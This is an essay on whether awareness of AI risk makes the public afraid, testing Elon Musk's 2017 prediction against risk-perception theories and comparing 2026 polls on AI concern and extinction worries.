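# Does awareness of AI risk make people afraid? Musk's 2017 prediction and the measurement of public opinion

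## Musk's 2017 prediction and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people once thought needed a human mind, such as translating a letter, playing the board game Go or holding a conversation. Pollsters have asked the public about it since the mid-2010s. People who think advanced AI is dangerous often explain public calm by saying that most people don't yet know what is coming. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, expressed this view in July 2017, when he told a meeting of US state governors that awareness would make people extremely afraid.

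Musk's prediction is about public opinion, which researchers can measure. He worded it loosely, at the end of a long question-and-answer session, so whether it came true depends a good deal on how one interprets it.

### What Musk said in Providence

Musk spoke on Saturday 15 July 2017 in the closing session of the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, where Tesla had its battery factory, interviewed him. The association had advertised a conversation about new technology in energy and transport (*Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear*), and AI took up only a small part of the hour (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*).

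Musk made the prediction after Sandoval passed on a question about whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk talked about the danger of AI before he got to jobs. He said AI was a risk to civilisation as a whole, unlike car accidents or faulty drugs, and he didn't think people appreciated this. He said he kept sounding the alarm, but until people saw "robots going down the street killing people" they would not know how to react, because the danger "seems so ethereal". He added that governments normally set up a regulatory agency after bad things have happened, the public has protested, and companies have opposed regulation for many years. He thought that if governments waited for bad things to happen with AI, they would be too late.

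Two governors asked Musk for specifics. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, asked what a group of leaders should do. Musk said they should learn as much as possible, and he gave a hypothetical to show why. An AI with the goal of maximising a share portfolio might buy defence stocks and then start a war by hacking an airline's routing system, sending a passenger jet over a conflict zone and tipping off one side that an enemy aircraft was overhead. Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had spent his time in office cutting regulations, was not persuaded. He said people would ban natural gas if it were described to them as an invisible, odourless explosive, and he asked what rules Musk wanted beyond "slow down".

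Musk wanted a regulatory agency that would first find out what was going on in AI and then make rules. He expected companies to complain and threaten to move to China, but not to go. He said he was asking only for "awareness at the government level", and predicted that "once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid, as they should be."

The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future The World & Technology*, has those words, and the Associated Press reported them the same way. Rindels's *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future* instead has "you will be extremely scared", which addresses the governors. Musk most likely said "people", but Rindels's version is a fair guess at the meaning, since Musk's previous sentence was about government. Sandoval then moved to an audience question, so nobody asked Musk whose awareness he had in mind. Reading the remark as a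 claim about the general public is therefore an inference. It seems reasonable, because the "people" Musk had described earlier in the hour as failing to react to his alarms were plainly not just officials.

On a Tesla earnings call a few weeks later, Musk softened his position on policy but did not take back the prediction. He distinguished insight from oversight and said he did not want to stop AI development (by 2026 he was publicly supporting a slowdown). Korosec (2017) reported the call in full in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*.

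### How governors and researchers reacted

The governors who heard Musk's warning provide a very small test of his prediction. In KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hickenlooper said afterwards that "you could have heard a pin drop" and that he had thought about the warning more than about anything else from the weekend. Ducey heard the same warning and asked about red tape. An adapted copy of NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different* (2025) quotes Terry McAuliffe, then governor of Virginia, as recalling that Musk "scared a lot of the governors in the room". But of nearly 20 attendees, McAuliffe was the only governor to give a detailed recollection, and others remembered the session as unremarkable. Memories from eight years later are poor evidence of what anyone felt that afternoon, but they suggest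 that any fear mostly wore off.

AI researchers were largely annoyed by Musk's warning, and some thought he had the timing wrong. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that most of the 300 leading researchers he had recently surveyed expected human-level machines to take at least another 50 years. Walsh wanted regulation of "the stupid AI we have today", citing biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the harvesting of personal data. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the existential threat a distraction from the issues of jobs and weapons. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, said that the desire to dominate goes with testosterone, which machines lack, and has nothing to do with intelligence. Subbarao Kambhampati, head of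 the field's main professional association, complained in Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* that Musk was distorting public debate because he had such a large audience. Musk had cited his exposure to the most advanced systems, and David Ha, a Google researcher, replied that he had the same access and was "not impressed at all".

Most of these people were disputing whether anyone ought to be afraid, but their replies also bear on the prediction. They knew more about AI than almost anyone else in 2017 and had all heard the warning, yet it did not frighten them. So familiarity with the technology does not always cause fear, and a person can know an argument and think it wrong. Musk's defenders might answer that researchers have a stake in their own field, or that the machines of 2017 were not yet frightening. Opinion in the industry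 was shifting slightly toward concern. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reported that two leading laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, now had groups working on AI safety, although Etzioni still called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

Etzioni also came close to making a rival prediction in his reply. He wanted the public to have better information about what AI can and cannot do, so that people could tell science from science fiction, and he presumably expected this to calm them down.

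### The chain from insight to regulation

Taken together, Musk's remarks imply a sequence: government gains insight into AI, the public becomes aware of the danger, people become afraid, and regulation follows. He never stated the whole sequence at once, and he did not say how insight inside an agency would reach the public. In the usual course of regulation he described, a disaster makes people afraid, but in this sequence awareness has to make them afraid before a disaster happens.

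Musk's prediction that awareness would make people afraid fits poorly with his complaint that the danger seems too "ethereal" for the public to react to until it sees killer robots. By 2017 he had been issuing warnings for years. In 2014, as KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* recounts, he compared AI developers to people summoning demons. By awareness, he may well have meant more than having heard a warning, something closer to the first-hand exposure he claimed for himself. But if only frightened people count as truly aware, the prediction can never fail, so anyone testing it has to measure awareness with questions that don't ask about fear.

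Musk's prediction covers only the step from awareness to fear. Regulation is a separate matter, since public fear may not lead to it and officials may regulate something that nobody fears.

"As they should be" is a separate claim, a judgement that fear is the right response. Whether it is correct depends on how dangerous AI is, not on how many people are afraid, so no poll can settle it.

### Awareness, concern, fear and the possible readings

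Awareness of AI means having heard of it, read about it or used it, and pollsters usually measure it by asking how much a person has heard. Awareness of AI risk means knowing the specific warnings, such as the argument that AI could escape human control. Someone can use a chatbot every day without ever hearing that argument, or know the argument well without ever using one.

Concern is a stated worry, which may be mild. A person can tell a pollster that AI concerns them "somewhat" without feeling any emotion about it. Fear is an emotion, and to measure it pollsters have to ask whether people feel afraid, scared or anxious. Perceived likelihood is how probable a person thinks a harm is, which is different from both concern and fear. For example, one person may put extinction risk, the possibility that AI ends or nearly ends human life, at 10% and not be afraid, while another thinks it remote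 and dreads it.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything a person cares about, and it can change while opinion stays the same. Keeter's *Polling course overview* gives an example from the polling organisation Pew Research Center. After the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, views on whether abortion should be legal did not shift dramatically, but the share of registered voters who called the issue very important to their vote rose from 43% in March to 56% in August. Similarly, many people could fear AI and still care much more about paying the rent. Musk's prediction is only about fear, but the regulation he hoped for probably requires salience too.

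With these terms, the prediction splits into several, and they do not all face the same test.

| Reading of the prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of AI brings fear | Fear grows as more people hear about and use AI, and those who have heard most are more afraid than similar people who have heard little | Use and familiarity spread while fear stays flat or falls, or the best informed are the calmest |
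| Awareness of risk brings fear | People who learn the specific warnings become more afraid than people who read something neutral | People take in the warnings and can repeat them, yet feel no more afraid |
| "Afraid" means concerned | Worry about AI is more common among aware people and rises with awareness | Aware people worry no more than others |
| "Afraid" means feeling fear | Aware people report being very scared or anxious | Worry rises but few people report the emotion |
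| "People" means most people | More than half of those aware are afraid | The afraid remain a minority of the aware, however vocal |
| "People" means some people | The afraid are few, but their share grows with awareness | Their share does not grow |
| "People" means officials | Lawmakers who study AI become afraid | They study it and stay calm, or worry about something else |

The weakest combination is that some people become more concerned after hearing about AI, which would be surprising only if it were false. The strongest is that most people feel intense fear once they know the warnings. This is closest to what Musk said, because he used the word "extremely". He gave no date, so a defender can always explain low fear by saying that people are not yet aware of the risk, but this explanation becomes less plausible as awareness spreads.

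### Survey terms

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from the population, so everyone has a known chance of being included. Pew Research Center, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, draws random addresses from the US Postal Service's list, recruits one randomly selected adult from each household, and keeps a standing pool of about 10,000 people. It interviews those who are not online by telephone. Some groups answer less often than others, so pollsters weight the responses. If people without degrees are underrepresented in the sample, for example, each of their answers counts for more.

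An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Because the volunteers aren't chosen at random, the results depend far more on weighting. When Pew Research Center (2023) compared randomly recruited and opt-in samples with high-quality government data on 28 variables, the opt-in samples had on average twice the error. Some volunteers also answer insincerely. Keeter describes an opt-in survey that asked people whether they had a licence to drive a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes, although the entire US Navy is less than 0.2% of the adult population. Such answers inflate the share of people who appear to hold any rare or extreme view, which may include being "extremely afraid".

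The margin of error is the range around a poll's result within which the true figure probably lies, allowing for chance in who was selected. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With an even split, this is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 people and about 1 for 10,000. The margin on a change between two polls is wider. If two separate polls of 1,000 people find 40% and then 43% afraid, chance alone could easily explain the difference, since the margin on the change is more than 4 points. The formula assumes random selection, so it does not apply to polls of volunteers, and PBS's *your guide to understanding polls* treats a missing margin of error as a warning sign. The formula also does not cover errors caused by the wording of a question.

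A repeated cross-section puts the same question to a fresh sample each time. It shows how the population has changed but not which individuals changed. If 30% are afraid in both years, perhaps nobody moved, or perhaps a tenth of the public became afraid while another tenth got over it. A panel study can tell these apart because it goes back to the same people. (The word "panel" causes some confusion. Pew's standing pool is a panel, but a survey drawn from it counts as a panel study only if it follows the same members' answers over time.)

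Even a panel study leaves the question of cause open. If awareness of AI and fear of it rise together for five years, awareness may have caused the fear, or anxious people may have looked for news about AI. A third factor may also have caused both. For example, a wave of layoffs that employers blame on software could put AI in the headlines and make people fear for their jobs, even if no one learned any arguments about losing control of machines. Comparing individuals has the same problem, because people who have heard a lot about AI may also differ from those who haven't in age, schooling and income.

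A survey experiment deals with this by randomly giving half of a sample a warning about AI and the other half something neutral, then asking everyone the same questions. The random split should make the halves alike in everything else, so a difference in fear larger than chance would produce is the effect of the warning. But the experiment usually measures how one short text affects people who answer a few minutes later, while Musk was talking about a whole society learning about the risk over a longer period.

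## Theories of how knowledge of a risk affects fear

Musk assumed that people were calm about AI because they knew too little about it. Scientists and officials have often assumed the opposite about other technologies, that people fear them because they know too little. Researchers have tested this second idea for about forty years and found that knowledge affects fear less than either view implies. Other theories attribute fear to people's values, the qualities of the risk itself, gut feeling or news coverage, and each leads to a different prediction about AI.

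### The deficit model and its reverse

According to the deficit model, people resist new technology out of ignorance, and would be less suspicious of nuclear power or genetic engineering if they understood the science. This implies that fear of AI will fall as people learn how the systems work. Oren Etzioni seems to have hoped for something like this when he answered Musk in 2017.

Musk's prediction reverses the deficit model. The two views differ over which expert has the right attitude, but in both, the public would share that attitude if people knew what the expert knows.

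*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) was the largest early test of the deficit model. The researchers gathered raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries, mostly from 1989 to 2004, that had quizzed people on science and asked what they thought of it. A typical quiz item asked whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. For each survey, the researchers estimated how attitudes varied with quiz scores among people of the same age, sex and education. The average of the 499 estimates was 0.08, meaning that people who scored one standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher on the quiz typically had attitudes only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. The effect is small but fairly robust. When the researchers added 200 hypothetical results of zero to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average fell only to 0.05.

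The association between general scientific knowledge and favourable attitudes depended on the subject. It was 0.14 for science in general, about the same for nuclear power, roughly zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. One environmental item asked whether modern science would solve our environmental problems with little change to our way of life, which a well-informed person could doubt without being afraid. Knowledge of biology, however, was associated with more favourable attitudes to modified food, at about 0.07 if one adds up the coefficients in the researchers' model. Knowledge of the particular subject therefore seems to matter more than a general scientific education. This leaves some room for Musk's prediction, which concerned a very particular kind of knowledge.

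*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to most of the world, using a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. The estimated association between science knowledge and attitudes to science was 0.158 after controls, and people who knew more science thought better of it in every country except Morocco. The measures were crude, since the knowledge score came from three questions, one of which asked whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine, and the attitude questions were about the benefits of science and did not mention fear.

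Some studies found that better-informed people were more worried. Sturgis and colleagues cite research on biofuels in which people who knew more of the science saw more risk. Allum and colleagues describe British research in which people with more textbook knowledge were less favourable to experiments on human embryos. In another British study, people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to hold either very positive or very negative views of it, so knowledge may sometimes strengthen opinions without pushing them in one direction.

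These findings count slightly against Musk's prediction, since knowledge of science usually goes with approval of it. But a quiz about lasers does not measure awareness of risk, and someone can approve of science and still be afraid of one of its products. The surveys also do not show whether knowledge causes approval. Allum and colleagues deliberately made no causal claim, and people who already like science may learn more about it.

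### Nanotechnology and cultural values

Researchers used an experiment to test whether knowing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, causes people to view it differently. In the 2000s few people claimed to know much about it, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators concluded that support would grow as awareness spread, an idea researchers call the familiarity hypothesis. Others suspected that learning about such a strange new science would make people anxious, as Musk later expected of AI.

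Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues tested these ideas in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). They gave some of their roughly 1,850 subjects balanced information about the risks and benefits and gave others none, then compared the two groups' opinions. The information divided people by their values, according to a research brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009). Compared with similar people who had read nothing, those with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to favour free markets and clear lines of authority, came to see mostly benefits. Those with communitarian and egalitarian values, who tend to blame industry for inequality and pollution, came to see mostly risks. Kahan calls this cultural cognition, people's tendency to form beliefs about facts, including how dangerous something is, that suit their group's values.

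The experiment also explains the earlier polls. People with pro-business values were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. Kahan says in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that those enthused by technology "tend to learn about new technologies before other people do". Their outlook made them both familiar with the subject and favourable towards it. The same may be true of AI. If early users of chatbots are calm about AI, this doesn't show that using a chatbot calms people down.

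If cultural cognition applies to AI, more awareness will polarize the public, and an average may not show it. Suppose a warning about AI raises the share who are afraid from 40% to 60% in one half of the public and lowers it from 40% to 20% in the other. A national poll would show 40% both before and after, and a pollster might conclude that the warning had no effect.

However, the experiment tests Musk's claim only indirectly. Kahan's subjects read a balanced account, and a one-sided warning might alarm people of every outlook. The subjects also judged whether benefits outweigh risks, which a person can do without feeling afraid.

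### Dread, the unknown and the affect heuristic

Another possibility is that the effect of knowledge depends on what there is to know about the risk. In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to score the riskiness of everyday and exotic hazards, an approach now called the psychometric paradigm. In one early study, *Rating the Risks*, they gave a list of 30 activities and technologies to students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), members of another club and a group of experts. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. They also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether its risk is voluntary, controllable, familiar or dreaded.

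The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, but the other groups' scores followed it only moderately. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts thought it much less risky. They differed partly because people imagined a catastrophe. Nearly 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous for nuclear power. An official safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with a chance of about one in two million in a given year. Dread also mattered. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' scores almost perfectly from ratings of dread, ratings of how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' scores.

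The nine qualities tended to occur together, so two factors could summarize them. Psychologists usually call these "dread", for risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and "unknown", for risks that seem new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. On this theory, awareness of AI and awareness of its risks should have opposite effects on how risky AI seems. Using a chatbot every day should make AI seem less risky by making it more familiar, while the argument that AI could escape human control and kill everyone should make it seem riskier by adding to dread. The psychometric paradigm therefore gives Musk's prediction some support if by awareness he meant knowing the warnings.

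That support is indirect, because Slovic's group compared hazards with one another, using ratings averaged over many people. They found that the hazards people dread are the ones they call risky, but did not show that a person who learns a dreadful fact about a technology becomes more afraid of it.

Dread doesn't fully explain how people judge risks, either. Slovic (2012) points out in *The perception gap* that the public sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks but worries much less about medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Compared with the public, most radiation experts rate nuclear power as less risky and X-rays and radon as more risky. Slovic attributes this difference partly to trust. If he is right, the effect of learning about AI will also depend on whether people trust the companies that build it.

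Slovic also helped to develop the theory of the affect heuristic, which holds that people often judge a risk by a mental shortcut: they consult their affect, a quick feeling that something is good or bad. If they like a technology, they tend to think it useful and safe, and if they dislike it, useless and dangerous, even though many technologies are both useful and dangerous. This would explain how people can have opinions about something they barely know. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, start from the fact that people who know little about nanotechnology readily judge whether its risks outweigh its benefits.

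On this view, a warning about AI causes fear only if it changes how people feel about AI. A careful argument about loss of control may have no emotional effect, while a film of a robot attacking someone might frighten people without teaching them anything. That would explain Musk's complaint that the danger seemed too ethereal for people to react to. People who enjoy their chatbot may also dismiss the warnings.

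### How alarm spreads and fades

Most people hear about a risk like this from someone else, and their reaction depends a good deal on how they hear about it. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause an uproar. They compared society to a stereo receiver. Information about a risk passes through "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, newspapers, activist groups and friends, who select some of it, play it up or down, and pass it on. Fear can grow when coverage is heavy, when experts dispute the facts, when reporters dramatise events, or when the subject brings to mind powerful images such as mushroom clouds.

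Kasperson and colleagues' main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, greater opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. They explain this by the accident's signal value, meaning what people infer from an event about the future. A train wreck can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because everyone understands trains. A small reactor accident alarms people because they take it as a sign that nobody is in control and that worse may follow. Kasperson and colleagues also cite officials' resignations on grounds of conscience, which the public may take as a sign that managers are hiding something. AI researchers who quit and then criticise their employers could have the same effect.

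If this account is right, fear of AI should rise as news coverage becomes heavier and more dramatic, and jump after striking events, even if people learn very little. Reassurance may not help much. Kasperson and colleagues thought that public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and make them more concerned if they already fear it. So researchers who contradicted Musk in public may have worried some readers more than they calmed them.

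Society can also play a risk down. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, in which the public took relatively little interest although the dangers were serious and well documented. These cases fit poorly with the idea behind Musk's prediction, that awareness of a risk makes people afraid. Warnings about smoking were widespread by the 1980s, and many people who knew them kept smoking.

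Social amplification can fit almost any outcome after the event. Researchers can attribute panic to society amplifying a risk and indifference to society attenuating it. Even direct experience can have either effect in this account, since driving reassures people and tornadoes alarm them. The authors called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict particular public reactions. To test it on AI, researchers would have to measure news coverage separately from public opinion and show that the coverage changed first.

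Alarm may also fade. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay about the environmental movement. At first a problem worries experts but the public hardly notices it, which is roughly where Musk thought AI stood in 2017. Then a dramatic event brings what Downs called "alarmed discovery", and people demand a solution and expect one soon. Later they realise how much a solution would cost, grow bored or discouraged, and turn to other issues. The problem usually remains, and interest in it sometimes revives.

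Downs's cycle describes public attention, which is closer to salience than to fear. Someone who has stopped thinking about AI may still tell a pollster that it worries them. The cycle is therefore compatible with Musk's prediction, but it suggests that a surge of alarm would not keep AI near the top of people's priorities for long. Downs expected attention to fade when most people do not suffer from the problem themselves, so it might last if AI put large numbers of people out of work.

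### Groups of worriers about AI

Researchers have started to apply these theories to AI, though rarely to the danger Musk had in mind. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025. People tended to accept AI where it helps a human expert, as in medical diagnosis, and to resist it where it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. The review concludes that support and resistance do not depend on knowledge alone, and it stresses culture, ethics and trust in institutions. It also notes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work, was almost absent from the surveys and experiments it covered.

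Kahan's experiment suggests looking for separate groups of people instead of a single average. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, did this with answers from 5,255 American adults whom Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups whose members answer a set of questions in similar ways. Six of the nine questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. The other three asked about excitement, trust and regulation. The authors settled on four groups:

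| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned about most risks, and want more regulation |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned about nearly everything |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned, and either distrust AI or are unsure about it |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed answers, with the most trust and excitement |

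The 29% who were extremely concerned about nearly everything resemble the public Musk predicted, but the study can't show whether awareness put them in that group because it didn't measure how much people knew about AI. Its six questions about specific risks also measured concern, not fear, and none mentioned losing control of AI or extinction.

The boundaries between the groups are also less firm than the names suggest. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried. They chose four because the improvements were shrinking and a fifth group would have made the smallest one only 1.5% of the sample. Three of the groups differ mainly in whether people chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" for most of the risks, so they could simply be different levels of the same concern. There is some evidence that the groups differ in kind, since the Moderate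 Skeptics had the lowest opinion of AI as a driver despite being less concerned than the two largest groups. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust, but their own figures fit that explanation badly. About 46% of the Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68% of the Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of the Extreme Alarm group.

Age, sex, education, politics and the other background characteristics did little to predict which group a person belonged to. A general tendency to worry may predict this better. The Extreme Alarm group also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers in their community as more serious than the other groups did, although the differences were modest. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for the theory that a person's worldview shapes their fears across many subjects. They didn't measure worldviews directly, so an anxious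 temperament would explain the pattern just as well. Either way, some people who are alarmed about AI would be alarmed about most things, regardless of what they had heard about AI.

An earlier study of 2,700 Americans, using 2020 data, also found separate groups. Rafe and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues sorted people by the risks and benefits they saw in AI, and classed 33.3% as negative, 28.5% as ambivalent, 24.0% as tepid, 7.5% as ambiguous and 6.6% as indifferent. The large ambivalent group is a problem for a simple version of the affect heuristic, in which people who see great benefits should see little risk.

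Better-informed people are not always more cautious. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, nearly all of them students and most from computing and data programmes at one American university. They asked respondents how concerned they were about twelve named risks. They then described ten uses of AI without naming any risks, and asked how risky each seemed and how willing respondents would be to adopt it. Students in AI-related fields were more concerned about the named risks than the others were, but they saw less risk in the ten examples and were more willing to adopt the systems. This gives a little support to the idea that awareness brings concern, and rather more to the idea that people can be concerned about AI and still be willing to use it. But the comparison group had only 23 people, and the researchers measured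 risk awareness by ratings of concern, so the study cannot show that awareness leads to concern.

The theories can all be tested on AI, but they call for different kinds of data:

| Theory | Prediction about AI | Data that could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's prediction | People become more afraid as they learn the warnings | Experiments that give a warning to people chosen at random |
| Deficit model | People become less afraid as they learn how AI works | Experiments that teach people how AI works and then measure fear |
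| Cultural cognition | Information drives people with different values apart | Experiments that record people's values before they read anything |
| Psychometric paradigm | Familiarity makes AI seem less risky, and warnings about loss of control make it seem more so | Ratings of dread, familiarity and risk from the same people over time |
| Affect heuristic | Vivid warnings cause more fear than abstract ones | Experiments that present the same facts vividly or drily |
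| Social amplification | Fear follows the amount and drama of news coverage | Frequent polls set against counts of news stories |
| Issue-attention cycle | Attention surges and then fades, even if people stay worried | Many years of polls on both worry about AI and the country's most important problems |

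## How samples and question wording change the measured level of fear

Testing any of these theories requires a measure of fear, but most pollsters don't ask about fear. They ask whether AI will do more harm than good, how big a risk it is or how concerned people are, and journalists often report the answers as fear. The choice of question greatly affects the results. In the spring of 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,099 American adults dozens of questions about AI. YouGov (2026) found that 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, 45% were at least somewhat concerned that it would end the human race, and 23% felt scared by advances in AI. The same people answered all these questions in the same week, so neither the sample nor the news can explain the differences.

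### The questions pollsters ask

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) includes a question asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel "more concerned than excited", more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. The question measures the balance between the two feelings but not the strength of either. Someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited would give the same answer as someone who is terrified, while someone equally thrilled and terrified would choose the middle answer.

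The 9% is also much smaller than the share of Americans who feel some excitement. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about excitement and concern separately in a national telephone poll in March and found that 35% were excited and 80% were concerned. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both.

Another common question is whether AI will do "more harm than good". In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% expected more harm in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good. The question doesn't measure how much harm people expect, so someone who expects slightly more spam counts the same as someone who expects a catastrophe. People can also think AI's risks outweigh its benefits without having negative feelings about it. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from March in which voters thought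 the risks outweighed the benefits by 57% to 34%, but only 46% had negative feelings about AI, against 26% with positive ones.

Some questions measure how strongly people feel by offering a scale, often from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned". Pollsters usually add the top two answers together for the headline. People can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost anything unpleasant, so the combined figure may include many people who hardly think about AI. If the question doesn't name a harm, it is also unclear what they are concerned about. Fox News found in late 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, but some of them may have been thinking of jobs and others of scams.

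Some researchers present a statement and ask whether people agree. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers offered one statement that creating AI is wrong and another that it would be irresponsible not to create it. Some people agree with almost any statement, so a survey with only the first would overcount pessimists. A long statement can also contain more than one claim. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% said AI would have "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control". A person might well expect surprises from AI without expecting to lose control of it.

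Other questions measure perceived likelihood but not fear. The polling firm Public First, for the news outlet *Politico*, asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and offered answers including "almost certain", "significant" and "moderate". Most people find these words easier than percentages, but nobody knows what percentage a respondent means by "moderate".

Ranking questions make people compare risks with each other. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. This comparison is a useful check on polls that mention no other danger, but it doesn't show what people would put second. If everyone thought AI was the next most likely cause after nuclear war, AI would score zero. It is also useful to compare worries about AI with each other. Clearer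 Thinking had people rate 16 concerns about AI, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came out well ahead of the rest.

Asking people to choose between two concerns can give very different results from asking them to rate each one. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were chosen by 52% and autonomous agents by 33%. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Both results can be right, because people who worry more about human misuse may still worry about AI acting on its own.

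Emotion checklists come closer to fear. YouGov's question was "how you feel about advances in artificial intelligence", and people could select as many words as they liked:

| Kind of feeling | Words selected, with the share who chose each |
|---|---|
| Uneasy | Cautious (54%), concerned (47%), skeptical (38%), scared (23%), overwhelmed (14%) |
| Favourable | Curious (31%), hopeful (23%), impressed (21%), excited (16%) |
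| Neither | Indifferent (11%) |

Twice as many people called themselves concerned as called themselves scared, which is good evidence that polls of concern overstate fear. Ticking "scared" doesn't show how scared someone is, or of what. Some people probably also skim the list and stop after ticking two or three words, so the 23% for "scared" could be too low.

The Chapman Survey of American Fears, which Chapman University in California has run since 2014, comes closest to measuring Musk's "extremely afraid". Respondents rate how afraid they are of each item on a long list, from "not afraid" to "very afraid". This measures both the emotion and its strength, and it allows comparison with fears unrelated to technology. It doesn't measure how likely people think each thing is. People answering about dozens of items may also start to rate how bad each would be rather than how afraid they feel.

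### Four polls on AI and human survival

Four polls in 2026 asked Americans about something like the worst case, and the results ranged from 27% to 73%. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports the results of a *Politico* poll. A Reuters/Ipsos poll asked voters about AI getting out of control, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026). The lowest figure, 27%, comes from the online magazine The Argument, whose director of political data presented it in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

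| Poll | Answer counted | Share | Sample | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Adults, by telephone | Published 30 September |
| *Politico* and Public First | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 2,064 adults, online | 13–15 September |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% | Registered voters | Six days to 5 October |
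| The Argument | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June |

Much of the spread reflects question wording rather than disagreement. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity could, without contradicting herself, tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Public First that the risk is moderate, Ipsos that she is worried, and The Argument that extinction is unlikely. Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with, since "could potentially" requires very little certainty and a threat to survival is less than extinction. To express concern, The Argument's respondents had to say that extinction would probably happen.

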